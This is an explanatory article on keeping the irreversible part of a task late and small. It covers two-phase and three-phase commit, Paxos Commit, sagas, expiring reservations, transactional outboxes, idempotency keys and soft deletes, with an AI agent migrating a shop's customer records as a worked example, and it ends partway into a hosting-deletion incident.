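# Two-phase commit, dry runs and staged rollouts: making the irreversible part of a task late and small

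## What is a task's point of no return, and why move it?

Two-phase commit, dry runs and staged rollouts are methods that software engineers use to keep the irreversible part of a task late and small. Two-phase commit lets several databases accept or reject a change together. A dry run reports what an action would do without doing it. A staged rollout gives a new version of a program to a few users before the rest. With all three methods, engineers do the reversible work first, check it, and leave the irreversible step until the end.

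The rule is older than computers. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the database transaction to contract law, where the parties negotiate for as long as they like and a signature then binds them all at once. He also cited bookkeeping, where an accountant who finds an error never alters the original entry but adds a new one to offset it.

### A shop moves its customer records

Suppose a shop keeps the records of 40,000 customers in one database table, with each address as a single line of text. The owner wants separate fields for street, town and postcode, and asks an AI agent to move the records to the new format, delete the old table, and email every customer asking them to check the new entry.

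An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. The model itself only produces text, including tool calls, which are requests to outside software to run a command, change a record or send an email. The runtime is the software around the model that carries out those calls and returns the results. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which a runtime can always roll back by cutting off the latest part, from the state of the world, which it can roll back only in part.

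A careful agent might take the job in this order:

| Step | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|
| Read the old records | There is nothing to undo |
| Create the new table and fill it | Yes, by dropping it, as long as nobody else has used it |
| Write the emails and leave them in a queue | Yes, by emptying the queue |
| Switch the shop's website to the new table | Yes, by switching back, but addresses that customers have entered since then are only in the new table |
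| Delete the old table | No, unless the shop kept a copy |
| Send the emails | No |

The point of no return is the moment in a task after which nobody can undo its effects at acceptable cost. If the shop has no backup, that moment comes when it deletes the old table. What counts as acceptable is a matter of judgment. A data-recovery firm might rebuild the table for a few thousand pounds, and whether that counts as undoing the deletion depends on what the table is worth. The irreversible window runs from the first effect that nobody can undo to the last, and stopping within it leaves lasting damage. For the shop, it runs from the deletion to the last email. In its guidance for software architects, Microsoft calls the step at the point of no return the "pivot transaction" and adds that every later step must then finish before the system is consistent again.

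Staging a change means preparing it but holding it back so that it has no outside effect yet, as with the emails in their queue. Committing means making prepared changes final and visible to others. Aborting means giving up a task before commit and discarding what the agent prepared.

Rollback restores the exact earlier state. Compensation is a second action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund or, in Gray's example, an extra payment to someone the firm underpaid. By Gray's rule, only further transactions can change the effects of a committed one, so a rollback issued after the commit does nothing. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, encountered this problem with an off-the-shelf tool that lets agents write to SQLite, a small database. The tool committed each update before it returned, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo.

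### Four kinds of effect

What someone can still do about an effect puts it into one of four kinds.

- Some effects the agent can hold back. The queued emails are an example, and deleting the queue leaves no trace outside the shop.
- Some effects a person or program can undo exactly, such as the new table before anyone uses it.
- Some effects allow only compensation. The shop's task has no clean case, but Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a travel-booking agent whose hotel reservation carries a cancellation fee.
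- Some effects are final once they happen: a delivered email, or a deleted table of which no copy exists.

An effect that is reversible at first can become irreversible. An email is easy to discard while it sits in a queue but final once it leaves, which is why Mohammadi and colleagues classify each effect separately by whether compensation can undo it and by whether the runtime can defer it. Gray had much the same idea in 1981. He called cash dispensers and aircraft wings "real" devices, whose actions nobody can undo, and concluded that a system must defer such actions until commit. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction design for agents, puts the boundary at the point where an effect becomes visible. Its runtime can restore a local file, but a message or a network request may become irreversible when it leaves.

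*Revisable by Design* defines an action as reversible if it has an inverse, meaning that doing the action and then its inverse leaves the world as it was. Classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) reports it, is looser, requiring only that some sequence of actions leads back to the starting state. Neither definition specifies who must be able to undo the action, which matters a lot in practice. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an effect as reversible only if the runtime can restore the earlier state on its own. By that definition, deleting a file from somebody else's server is irreversible, even if the server's owner has a backup.

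Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Their tests showed that restoration can still erase someone else's work under these conditions. They let an agent edit a file, let a second writer add a separate paragraph, and then restored the saved original. In all four variants, the file matched the original byte for byte, but the second writer's paragraph was lost. A three-way merge, which compares the original with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's work, but it made no change when both edits fell on the same line. The shop has this problem as soon as its website switches over, because putting the old table back would erase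 every address that a customer has corrected since.

Raters can disagree about how reversible a real tool's effects are. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call, using five classes from "no effect" to "irreversible". Of the 203 tools with any effect, their draft labels classed 115 as irreversible and only 31 as exactly restorable. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a harder-to-reverse class. One co-author's assisted review can't settle which labels are right, but it suggests that first guesses tend to overstate how reversible tools are, and it supports the pair's default of treating any unrecognised call as irreversible.

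### How late, how long, how much

Engineers can measure the irreversible window by how late it opens, how long it lasts and how much it affects. Suppose the conversion takes two hours and the mail server needs ten minutes to send 40,000 emails. An agent that converts a record, deletes the old row and emails its owner before moving to the next customer opens the window within the first second and keeps it open for the full two hours. An agent that follows the order in the table opens it after two hours and closes it about ten minutes later. Both affect 40,000 customers. A third agent might email 400 people and wait a day for complaints before emailing the rest. This makes the window much longer, but a bad email reaches 400 people instead of 40,000. Improving one measure can worsen another, so engineers have to choose which matters most for the task.

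Each of the usual methods works mainly on one of them:

- Two-phase commit shortens the window. Gray gives its purpose as minimising the time in which a participant may not back out on its own.
- Compensation makes the window open later, because steps that someone can offset afterwards no longer count as its start. Microsoft advises architects to place irreversible steps after all critical validations have succeeded.
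- An expand-contract migration, a database change that adds the new form, runs old and new side by side and removes the old form last, makes the window open later.
- A canary release, which gives a new version to a small share of users or machines first, reduces how much the window touches.
- A blue-green release, which runs two full versions side by side and switches traffic from one to the other, shortens the window to little more than the switch.
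- A dry run lets the window open later in the sense that counts, since people find faults before the first real effect.
- A grace period, a delay between an accepted request such as a deletion and its permanent effect, also makes the window open later.
- A runtime that holds an agent's outgoing calls until the rest of the work has passed inspection makes the window open later, and so does training an agent to plan in that order.

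### What delay is worth

Delaying a final step slows the task, so it needs a justification. Economists developed one in 1974 for decisions about land that destroy something for good, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate paper by Claude Henry. As *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) summarizes the result, someone with an all-or-nothing choice does best to delay if the benefits are uncertain, the decision is irreversible and waiting can teach them something, even when waiting has a cost.

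The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that its owner can keep or permanently clear for farmland. Clearing it later yields 140. Keeping it yields 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. An owner who waits to find out can keep a valuable forest for 320 or clear an ordinary one for 140, whereas an owner who commits at the start to keeping the forest forever gets only 60 if it is ordinary.

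Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, wrote the gain from waiting as a difference. With E for the expected (probability-weighted) value, and with the two choices renamed for the shop's task:

option value = E[max(act, stop)] − max(E[act], E[stop])

E[max(act, stop)] is the average result for someone who learns the facts and then picks the better choice, while max(E[act], E[stop]) is the result for someone who must choose knowing only the averages. Learning the facts first never gives a worse average result, so the option value is never negative. The argument doesn't assume that the decision-maker dislikes risk.

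Now put numbers on the shop's final steps. Going ahead gains 100 with probability 0.9. Otherwise it loses 1,000, because the conversion mangled the addresses and the originals are gone. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10,

so the shop would do better to leave its old table alone, which is worth 0. Suppose instead that the agent runs a reliable check, at a cost of 5, just before the final step. In the bad case it aborts and loses nothing more:

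0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − 5 = 85.

In Fisher's formula the option to stop is worth 90, and the check uses up 5 of that. If the check misses half the bad cases, a 5 per cent chance of disaster remains:

0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 − 5 = 35.

Each additional percentage point of bad cases that the check misses lowers the plan's value by 1, and at 85 per cent missed the plan is worth nothing. The timing of the check matters as much as its quality. A perfect check that runs after half the damage is done also leaves the plan worth 35, because the bad case then loses 500 rather than 0. If the same check runs after the final step, the plan is worth −15.

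Delay gains nothing if no new information arrives in the meantime, as the OECD chapter notes. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, shows that it makes sense to commit only when the loss from waiting exceeds the expected value of the information still to come. Delay can also do permanent harm. The OECD's example is climate policy, where damage builds up while governments wait for better science; a shop whose old table is leaking customer data is in a similar position. Later economists doubted that the 1974 result holds when the choice is how much to do rather than whether to do it, though Narain and colleagues argue that it mostly does. The original result covers deleting a table, which is all-or-nothing, but the dispute applies to choosing how many customers to email on the first day.

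### Fast workers that someone may have to stop

A clerk emailing 40,000 customers by hand would need weeks, and the first puzzled replies would arrive while most of the emails were still unwritten, giving the clerk a chance to notice a mistake before sending the rest. An agent that finishes in ten minutes sends the last email before most customers have opened theirs, so almost nobody learns anything while the emails are going out. The shop therefore has to do any checking it wants before the agent starts sending.

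Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises research by the AI company Anthropic on its coding agent, reports that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. It also reports that only a tiny fraction of agents' actions, such as messages to outsiders, are irreversible. Because these actions are rare, holding back only those slows an agent much less than holding back every action.

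If someone stops the shop's agent at a random moment, the stop falls inside the window about 8 per cent of the time under the careful order (10 minutes out of 130) and nearly always under the customer-by-customer order. But people stop an agent when they see trouble, and the first trouble they see may well be an email that reads wrongly, sent after the old table has been deleted. Ten minutes is not long to notice a fault, decide and act. The stop button therefore protects the shop mainly during the two hours before the deletion, and the customer-by-customer order has no such period.

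## How does two-phase commit postpone the decision?

In the first phase of two-phase commit, each database makes its part of the change provisionally and reports whether it can finish. In the second, a program called the coordinator decides for all of them. Until then, the whole change can still be aborted. Gray described the protocol in his 1978 notes on database operating systems. A database that has reported itself ready must wait for the decision, sometimes for a long time, and much of the later work deals with this weakness.

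### A transfer between two banks

Suppose Alice moves £200 from her account at Bank A to an account at Bank B, and each bank keeps its balances in its own database. If Bank A's database subtracts the money and commits, and Bank B's database then fails before adding it, £200 disappears. If Bank B's database adds the money and commits first, and Bank A's database then fails before subtracting it, the transfer creates £200.

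Each database keeps a log, a file of changes that lets it redo or undo its work after a crash. It normally collects log records in memory and copies them to disk when convenient. Forcing a record means writing it to disk at once and doing nothing further until it is there. This is slower, but a forced record survives a crash and a record in memory does not. Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck (1986), in *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System*, specify which records each side must force. For Alice's transfer, the steps are:

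1. Each database makes its half of the change provisionally and locks the account, so that no other transaction can use it in the meantime.
2. The coordinator sends both databases a prepare request.
3. A database that can finish forces a prepare record, which names the transaction, the coordinator and the locks it holds. Only then does it vote yes. A database that can't finish forces an abort record, votes no and undoes its half at once, because a single no vote is a veto.
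4. If both votes are yes, the coordinator forces a commit record that lists both databases. If a vote is no or never arrives, it forces an abort record instead.
5. The coordinator sends commit messages to both databases and can tell Alice that the transfer has succeeded.
6. Each database forces its own commit record, sends an acknowledgement and releases its locks.
7. When both acknowledgements have arrived, the coordinator writes an end record, without forcing it, and discards its information about the transfer.

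The whole transfer becomes irreversible with a single disk write in step 4, when the coordinator saves its commit record. A crash before that write completes ends in an abort at both banks, and a crash after it ends in a commit at both. Neither bank has made its new balance final at that point, and Bank B might not do so until the next day if its machine is down, but recovery will complete the change. This depends on the logs surviving, and Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, explicitly assume that a failed machine stops but does nothing wrong and loses none of its recorded state.

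### A crash at each step

After a crash, a recovery program reads the log and continues from the last record it finds.

| What crashes, and when | What its log contains | What recovery does |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's database, before its prepare record is on disk | No record of a vote | Undoes its half; the coordinator receives no vote and aborts |
| A bank's database, after its prepare record is on disk | A prepare record | Keeps the accounts locked and asks the coordinator for the outcome until it gets one |
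| The coordinator, before its commit record is on disk | No record of a decision | Aborts, and replies "abort" to any database that asks |
| The coordinator, after its commit record is on disk | A commit record with no end record | Sends the commit messages again until both databases acknowledge |
| A bank's database, after its own commit record is on disk | A commit record | Completes its half from the log without asking anyone |

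Recovery works only if each side writes its record to disk before it sends the corresponding message. Suppose Bank B's database voted yes and then crashed before its prepare record reached the disk. On restart it would find no record of its vote and undo its half of the transfer, while the coordinator, having received two yes votes, committed. Bank A would subtract £200 that Bank B never added. The coordinator could cause the same damage by sending a commit message before forcing its commit record to disk. If it crashed in between, one database might commit after receiving the message, and the restarted coordinator, finding no record of a decision, would tell the other to abort.

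### In doubt

A database can abort by itself for any reason only until it votes yes. Suppose Bank B's database has voted yes and the coordinator has stopped responding. The database can't safely abort, because the coordinator may have already written its commit record and Bank A may have subtracted the money. It can't safely commit either, because Bank A may have voted no. Bank B's log doesn't record which case applies, so its database is "in doubt" and must hold its locks until it receives the outcome.

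Bank B can sometimes learn the outcome by asking Bank A. If Bank A's database has received the commit message, Bank B can commit, and if Bank A's database voted no, Bank B can abort. But if both have voted yes and heard nothing more, neither can tell the other the outcome. Mohan and colleagues designed an extension in which databases consult each other like this, but left it out of their system because it needed extra messages or forced writes even when nothing went wrong.

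To see how long the doubt lasts, assume that a message takes 5 milliseconds and a forced write takes 2. These figures are illustrative.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The coordinator sends the prepare requests |
| 5 ms | The requests arrive, and both databases start forcing their prepare records |
| 7 ms | The records are on disk; both databases vote yes and are now in doubt |
| 12 ms | The votes arrive, and the coordinator starts forcing its commit record |
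| 14 ms | The commit record is on disk (the point of no return), and the coordinator sends the commit messages |
| 19 ms | The commit messages arrive and end the doubt |
| 21 ms | Both databases have forced their commit records; they acknowledge and release their locks |
| 26 ms | The acknowledgements arrive |

Each database is normally in doubt for 12 milliseconds. If the coordinator crashes at 13 milliseconds and someone restarts it three hours later, it finds no commit record and aborts the transfer, but both accounts have been locked for the whole three hours, about 900,000 times as long as usual. If it crashes just after writing the commit record but before sending anything, the wait is just as long but the transfer commits. The banks can't distinguish the two cases until the coordinator restarts.

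A locked account also holds up other people's transactions. Locking Alice's account may affect only her, but if the transfer also locks a fee account that 50 payments a second need to update, a three-hour delay leaves 540,000 payments waiting or refused.

Mohan and colleagues argued that this risk was very low because the protocol takes up little of a transaction's total time and well-managed machines seldom fail. The figures above partly support them. A coordinator crash strands the transfer only if it falls in the 14 milliseconds between sending the prepare requests and sending the commit messages. If the coordinator crashes once every 30 days, a particular transfer has about a 1 in 185 million chance of being stranded. But a coordinator that handles 100 transfers a second has, on average, 1.4 of them in that interval at any moment. Most crashes will therefore leave some data locked, and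 the harm depends on how long the repair takes.

### Presumed abort

If a database asks a restarted coordinator about a transaction it has no record of, the coordinator tells the database to abort. Mohan and colleagues noticed that this rule makes some of the bookkeeping unnecessary, and they called the version without it presumed abort. If a missing record always means "abort", the coordinator can discard its record of a transaction as soon as it decides to abort. Neither the coordinator nor the databases have to force an abort record to disk, and the databases don't have to acknowledge the abort message. A database that misses the message will still be told to abort when it asks.

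Under presumed abort, a database that has only read data replies "read" to the prepare request, releases its locks, writes nothing to its log and takes no part in the second phase. A transfer like Alice's, which changes both databases and commits, requires as many messages and log writes under presumed abort as under the basic protocol.

Since most transactions commit, the opposite presumption should save more messages and forced writes, but it is unsafe on its own. Suppose the coordinator crashes after Bank B has voted yes but before making a decision. On restart it finds no record, aborts its own part and discards the transaction. When Bank B's database queries the outcome, the coordinator again finds no record and this time replies "commit". Mohan and colleagues fixed this by having the coordinator force a list of the participants to its log before it sends any prepare request, so that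 after a crash it can send all of them an abort message. If *n* databases make changes, and *n* is more than one, their presumed-commit version saves *n* acknowledgements and *n* − 1 forced writes compared with presumed abort, even after counting the extra forced write at the start.

### Ending the wait by hand

Some organisations can't leave an account locked for three hours. The IBM system let an operator list the transactions in doubt and force each one to commit or abort. For cases where only the network link had failed, Mohan and colleagues suggested that the operator telephone the coordinator's site, ask what the coordinator had decided and force the same result.

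Without such a call, the operator is guessing. Suppose the operator at Bank A forces an abort, but the coordinator had committed. Bank B has then added £200 that Bank A never deducted. The protocol can't repair this because both databases have already made their changes final. Somebody has to notice the mismatch and compensate for it with another transaction, and by then the recipient may have spent the money.

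Database engineers call such a choice a heuristic decision, and either a person or a program can make one. X/Open's *Distributed Transaction Processing* (1991), which defines an interface called XA between coordinators and databases, allows a database to make a heuristic decision after it has prepared. The database must then record its choice, report it when the coordinator next makes contact, and keep the record until the coordinator allows it to be deleted, even if the choice matched the coordinator's decision. The rule can't prevent a mismatch, but it does reveal one. The glossary for WebLogic, BEA's transaction server, includes the result "HeuristicMixed", which means that some participants committed and others rolled back.

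Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes*, part of a software manual, explains that failures can block a participant indefinitely and that some applications can't tolerate this. *Two-Phase Commit Optimizations*, a journal paper, describes heuristic decisions, in which a blocked participant commits or aborts without waiting for the coordinator, as a practical necessity in commercial systems. It reports little known research on how they affect the protocol's reliability. The all-or-nothing guarantee therefore holds in practice only as long as no participant makes such a decision.

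### Three-phase commit

Skeen (1981), in *Nonblocking Commit Protocols*, worked out when a protocol can avoid the wait. For every state that a participant can be in, list the states that the others might be in at the same moment. Skeen proved that working participants never have to wait for a crashed one if and only if the protocol meets two conditions:

- No state's list includes both "committed" and "aborted".
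- If a participant is in a state where it can't yet tell that everyone voted yes, the list for that state doesn't include "committed".

In two-phase commit, a database that has voted yes and is waiting breaks both conditions, since another database might already have committed or aborted.

Skeen's remedy, three-phase commit, adds a state between voting and committing. Once all the votes are yes, the coordinator sends a "prepare to commit" message, waits for every database to acknowledge it, and then sends the commit message. Nobody can have committed while any database is still waiting for the "prepare to commit" message, and once a database has received it, everyone has voted yes and nobody has aborted.

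When the coordinator fails, the surviving databases choose one among themselves to replace it. The replacement aborts if it has only voted and commits if it has received the new message. Before announcing the result, it moves all the others into its own state, so that if it also fails, the next replacement will reach the same decision.

This works under two assumptions that Skeen states at the start, that the network never fails and that it reliably reports which machines have crashed. Suppose the coordinator fails just after Bank A's database has received the "prepare to commit" message, and the link between the banks breaks before Bank B's copy arrives. Each bank's database concludes that the other has crashed. Following the same rule, Bank A commits and Bank B aborts. Three-phase commit has lost £200, whereas two-phase commit would have left both accounts locked with the books still in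 agreement.

### Why some waiting has to remain

The difficulty with unreliable links is older than Skeen's protocol. Gray's 1978 notes illustrate it with two generals on separate hills who can win only if they attack at the same time, and whose messengers may be captured. If some exchange of messages were enough to coordinate the attack, there would be a shortest one that works. Its last messenger might be captured, so the plan would have to succeed without the last message. But then a shorter exchange would also work, which is a contradiction. So no fixed number of messages is enough.

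Two-phase commit allows agreement over an unreliable link by letting the banks act at different times, though the transfer may take longer to finish. Bank B can add the money hours after Bank A has subtracted it, as long as it does so eventually and keeps the account locked until then.

Skeen and Stonebraker (1983), in *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System*, proved that any protocol that always keeps the two banks in agreement must sometimes make one of them wait. If neither could wait, each would have to commit or abort on its own whenever the link broke and lost the messages in transit. In a run that would otherwise end with both banks committing, a break at the start would lead both to abort, and a break at the end would lead both to commit. Only one bank changes state at a time, so there is a first moment at which a break would lead one bank to commit while the other,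 whose state has not changed, would still abort, leaving them with different outcomes.

Alice's transfer involves only two sites, which usually can't tell a crashed machine from a broken link. Skeen and Stonebraker considered it senseless to use anything more elaborate than two-phase commit in this case, because one of the sites will have to wait anyway.

### Replicating the decision

Engineers can make this wait much rarer by adding machines. Two-phase commit blocks because the decision is on a single disk, which nobody can read while the coordinator is down. Paxos Commit, which Gray and Lamport introduced in 2004, keeps the record on several machines called acceptors. It needs 2*F* + 1 acceptors to keep working when *F* fail, so three acceptors can tolerate one failure.

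Each database sends its vote to the acceptors, which write it to disk and report to a leader. A vote counts once a majority of acceptors have recorded it. The transaction commits if a majority has recorded a yes vote from every database. If the leader fails, another takes over and asks a majority of acceptors what they have recorded. Any two majorities share at least one machine, so the new leader will find any vote that already counted, and it must keep that vote. If it finds no vote from a database, it can propose an abort on that database's behalf.

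Gray and Lamport criticised earlier schemes with replacement coordinators for not specifying what a participant should do when two machines both act as coordinator. In Paxos Commit, two rival leaders can slow the protocol down but can't produce contradictory outcomes, because every proposal has a number and the acceptors reject proposals with outdated numbers.

The point of no return has also moved, to the moment when a majority of acceptors have recorded the last outstanding yes vote. At that moment, no single machine yet has the evidence that the transaction has committed. The leader can establish this only once the acceptors' reports arrive.

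Some waiting is unavoidable, as Skeen and Stonebraker proved. If the network splits, a database that can't reach a majority of acceptors stays in doubt until the link is back. But that should happen far less often than a single coordinator failing. If each machine is down 0.1 per cent of the time, a single coordinator is down for almost nine hours a year, while at least two of three acceptors are down together for about a minute and a half. This assumes that the acceptors fail independently, which they wouldn't if they shared a power supply or a faulty software update.

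Gray and Lamport compared two-phase commit with Paxos Commit for a transaction with five participants. They assumed that the coordinator shares a machine with one participant and that Paxos Commit has enough acceptors to survive one failure. The table's figures for three-phase commit add Skeen's extra message and acknowledgement to their count for two-phase commit.

| Protocol | Messages | Message delays before participants have the outcome | What goes wrong |
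|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit | 12 | 4 | Participants wait if the coordinator fails |
| Three-phase commit | 20 | 6 | Participants can disagree if the network splits |
| Paxos Commit | 17 | 5 | Participants wait if they can't reach a majority of acceptors |
| Faster Paxos Commit | 20 | 4 | The same |

The faster version of Paxos Commit saves a step by having the acceptors report directly to the databases as well as to the leader. For a transaction of this size, it sends as many messages as three-phase commit, takes two fewer delays and stays correct when the network splits, so there is little reason to choose three-phase commit. Two-phase commit needs six disk writes for a five-participant transaction. Both versions of Paxos Commit add one more, which doesn't lengthen the wait for the disk. If no acceptor is allowed to fail (*F* = 0), there is only one acceptor and Paxos Commit becomes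 ordinary two-phase commit.

Mohan and colleagues had argued in 1986 that complicated protocols for rare failures weren't worth the extra work they added to normal operation. By 2004, Gray and Lamport thought that messages on a local network had become fast compared with disk writes, so that in many systems avoiding the wait should be worth the extra messages. Google's Spanner database avoids the wait in a different way. *Consus* (2016), a paper on a related commit protocol, describes Spanner as running ordinary two-phase commit, but with each participant made up of a group of machines that Paxos keeps in agreement. A participant can therefore still respond if one of its machines crashes.

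### Every participant needs a prepare step

All these protocols require each participant to be able to do its work provisionally and guarantee, before it votes, that it can finish. The participant must then hold the work in that state until someone else decides. The XA interface defines calls that let the coordinator tell a database to prepare, commit or roll back. After a crash, the coordinator can also request a list of the transactions that the database has prepared but not completed. X/Open requires every component in the transaction to be able to undo its work if the transaction rolls back. ISO/IEC published a technically identical text as an international standard in 1996, and many databases and message queues support XA.

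Email servers don't offer a prepare step. Once a server accepts a message, it is responsible for delivering it, and the standard mail protocol has no intermediate state in which the server has guaranteed delivery but is waiting for permission to send. Most web services likewise carry out a request when it arrives and report the result. Their operators have good reason not to offer a prepare step, because a yes vote would keep part of their data locked until somebody else's coordinator replied, and a careless or hostile customer could send prepare requests and never follow up.

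The shop from the previous section could use two-phase commit for its customer table and its own email queue, if both are in databases that support it. The new records and the queued emails would then either both become final or neither would. The protocol's guarantee ends at the queue, because the customers' mail servers can't take part. For services that can't take part, designers have to use reservations, or sagas, which are chains of steps that each have a compensating action.

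## What if a step cannot be held back?

When a service has no prepare step, designers can plan an action to offset its effects if a later step fails, or add a delay around the service so that the final request goes out or takes effect later.

### Sagas

A long-running database transaction holds on to data and makes shorter transactions wait. To reduce these delays, *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting it into a series of short transactions, called a saga, and letting other users' transactions run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole series completes or compensating transactions run to amend the part that was completed.

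Write T for a step and C for its compensation. If the fourth step of a saga fails, the sequence is

T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1.

Compensations usually run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* allows exceptions. Some compensations can run at the same time, and if one database is more sensitive to inconsistency than the others, its compensation should run first.

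Each short transaction in a saga is all-or-nothing, but the saga as a whole is not, because others can see each step as soon as it commits. The software-architecture site arc42 therefore describes a failed saga as compensated, never rolled back, because audit records remain, as does anything others have already observed.

### Booking a flight, a hotel and a car

A travel site books a £300 flight, a £400 hotel room and a hire car for one customer. The airline charges £60 to cancel, the hotel charges £40 and the car firm charges nothing.

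| Time | Step | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Book the flight | One seat fewer on sale, and £300 off the customer's card |
| 10:01 | Book the hotel | The hotel is now full |
| 10:03 | Try to book the car; the firm has none left | Nothing new |
| 10:04 | Cancel the hotel and receive £360 | The room is on sale again |
| 10:05 | Cancel the flight and receive £240 | The seat is on sale again |

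The customer has paid £100 for nothing. Someone else who searched for a room at 10:02 found the hotel full and booked elsewhere, and no compensation by the travel site can bring that guest back. Database engineers call it a dirty read when one transaction acts on data that another has changed but not finished with. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* also warns of lost updates, in which one saga overwrites another's changes without taking them into account.

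A label can mark work as unfinished. In an example from a conference talk by Richardson (2017), a shop stores a new order as "pending", reserves the customer's credit and only then marks the order "approved". Other programs can still read the order before it is approved, but the label shows that it is provisional. This helps only if those programs check the label.

The order of the bookings also affects the cost of failure. Suppose the airline refuses 2 per cent of requests, the hotel 5 per cent and the car firm 10 per cent. If the site books the flight first and the car last, the average loss in cancellation fees per attempt is

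0.98 × 0.05 × £60 + 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.10 × £100 = £12.25.

If it books the car first and the flight last, it pays a fee only when the airline refuses after both others have accepted:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.02 × £40 = £0.68.

So the steps most likely to fail should come early, and the steps that cost most to cancel should come late.

A failed step doesn't always require compensation. In Microsoft's example, a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel, and would rather stay at a different hotel than lose the flights. Microsoft advises designers to retry the step first, then look for a substitute, and compensate only as a last resort. If the choice has serious consequences or is hard to automate reliably, a person should make it.

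### The pivot step

Suppose the airline gives no refunds. Once the site has bought the ticket, going back would cost the customer the full £300, so the purchase is the saga's pivot, the step after which the saga can only go forward. The site should book the hotel and car first, because it can still cancel them. It can email the itinerary and add the loyalty points after buying the ticket, because it can repeat those steps until they work.

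Microsoft calls this last group "retryable" steps. A step belongs there only if repeated attempts will eventually succeed. Sending an email usually qualifies, because a mail server that is down today will probably be up tomorrow. Booking the hotel does not, because retrying will not create a room in a full hotel. If the site bought the ticket first and the hotel booking then failed, the customer would have a £300 ticket and no place to stay.

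AxonOps, a database tools company, lists emails and shipped goods as effects that a saga may be unable to compensate, and advises putting such steps last. That is right for emails, but an irreversible step that someone can refuse, such as buying the ticket, has to come before the retryable steps. An irreversible step that will always succeed eventually can come after the pivot.

If a task has two irreversible steps and someone can refuse either one, neither order is safe. If the customer also wants a non-refundable concert ticket, the site must buy one ticket first and risk being refused the other. To remove that risk, it needs to hold one ticket without paying for it.

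### Reservations that lapse

Many businesses already offer such holds, and the try-confirm-cancel protocol is built on them. The "try" request reserves something for a limited time, "confirm" makes the reservation final, and "cancel" releases it. If neither follows in time, the reservation lapses. Microsoft recommends much the same procedure, in which a task acquires every resource under a lock with a time limit, starts work only after acquiring all of them, and finishes before the first lock expires.

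Suppose each hold lasts 15 minutes, and the site places holds on the flight at 10:00, the hotel at 10:04 and the car at 10:09. The flight hold lapses at 10:15, so the site has six minutes to confirm all three. If it can't hold the car, it cancels the other two holds and nobody pays a fee.

An abandoned hold keeps the seat off sale for at most 15 minutes, whereas a yes vote in two-phase commit can tie it up indefinitely. But the time limit also weakens the guarantee. If the site confirms the flight at 10:14 and then crashes until 10:30, the other two holds lapse in the meantime, and the hotel may sell the room to someone else. By Skeen and Stonebraker's proof, some such risk is unavoidable once participants stop waiting after 15 minutes.

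### An outbox for messages

The shop from the first section has to update a customer's record and pass an email to a mail service, and its program may crash between the two. If the program updates the record first, the customer may never receive the email. If it sends the email first, the customer may read about an update that never happened.

A transactional outbox prevents both. The program writes the email as a row in an outbox table in the same database transaction as the new record, so either both commit or neither does. A separate program, often called a relay, reads the outbox, passes each email to the mail service and marks the row as sent. Microsoft recommends this design for compensating transactions that need to send messages, because it prevents message loss.

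The relay can also wait, say, ten minutes before sending each email, so that the shop can cancel it by deleting its row from the outbox.

The outbox ensures that every email goes out at least once, but duplicates are still possible. If the relay crashes after handing an email to the mail service but before marking the row, it will send the same email again on restart.

### Idempotency keys

A program that gets no reply to a request can't determine whether the request got lost, is still running, or succeeded but the reply got lost. If the request was to charge a card £300, trying again might charge the customer twice, and giving up might leave the ticket unpaid.

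Some operations are harmless to repeat. Setting an address to "12 Mill Lane" twice has the same effect as setting it once, and engineers call such an operation idempotent. Charging a card is not idempotent, but an idempotency key can make it so:

1. Before the first attempt, the travel site generates a unique identifier for this charge and saves it.
2. It includes the identifier in every attempt.
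3. The payment service makes the charge and stores the identifier with the result, in one transaction.
4. If the same identifier arrives again, the service returns the stored result and charges nothing.

Mistakes by either side can defeat this. If the site generates a new identifier for each attempt, the service will treat a retry as a new purchase. If the service stores the identifier only after making the charge, a crash in between leaves no record of the first attempt. A service that discards identifiers after a day will also charge again if a retry arrives later than that.

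Suppose one in 500 of the mail service's replies gets lost after the service accepts an email. Without keys, retrying would send a second copy to 80 of the shop's 40,000 customers. Once a service recognises keys, a program can safely retry the steps after the pivot, as a saga requires.

### Grace periods

A soft delete gives deletions a grace period. The service marks the data as deleted, hides it from users and schedules its permanent removal. Until then, anyone with the right permission can restore the data by removing the mark.

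Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes how the company, which hosts computer-vision projects, keeps deleted items in a trash folder for 30 days. Users can delete and restore items through its website or API, but they can also empty the trash immediately. An agent allowed to both delete items and empty the trash could make a deletion permanent with one more request, so the two permissions should be separate.

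A grace period also protects only against actions taken through the routes it covers. In April 2026, two customers of one hosting company lost their live databases through a route that the company's grace period didn't cover.

### PocketOS and Railway

Railway hosts software and databases for other businesses. It stores each database on a volume, which works like a disk. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before removing the data, but a deletion requested through its API, which lets outside software control an account, took effect at once.

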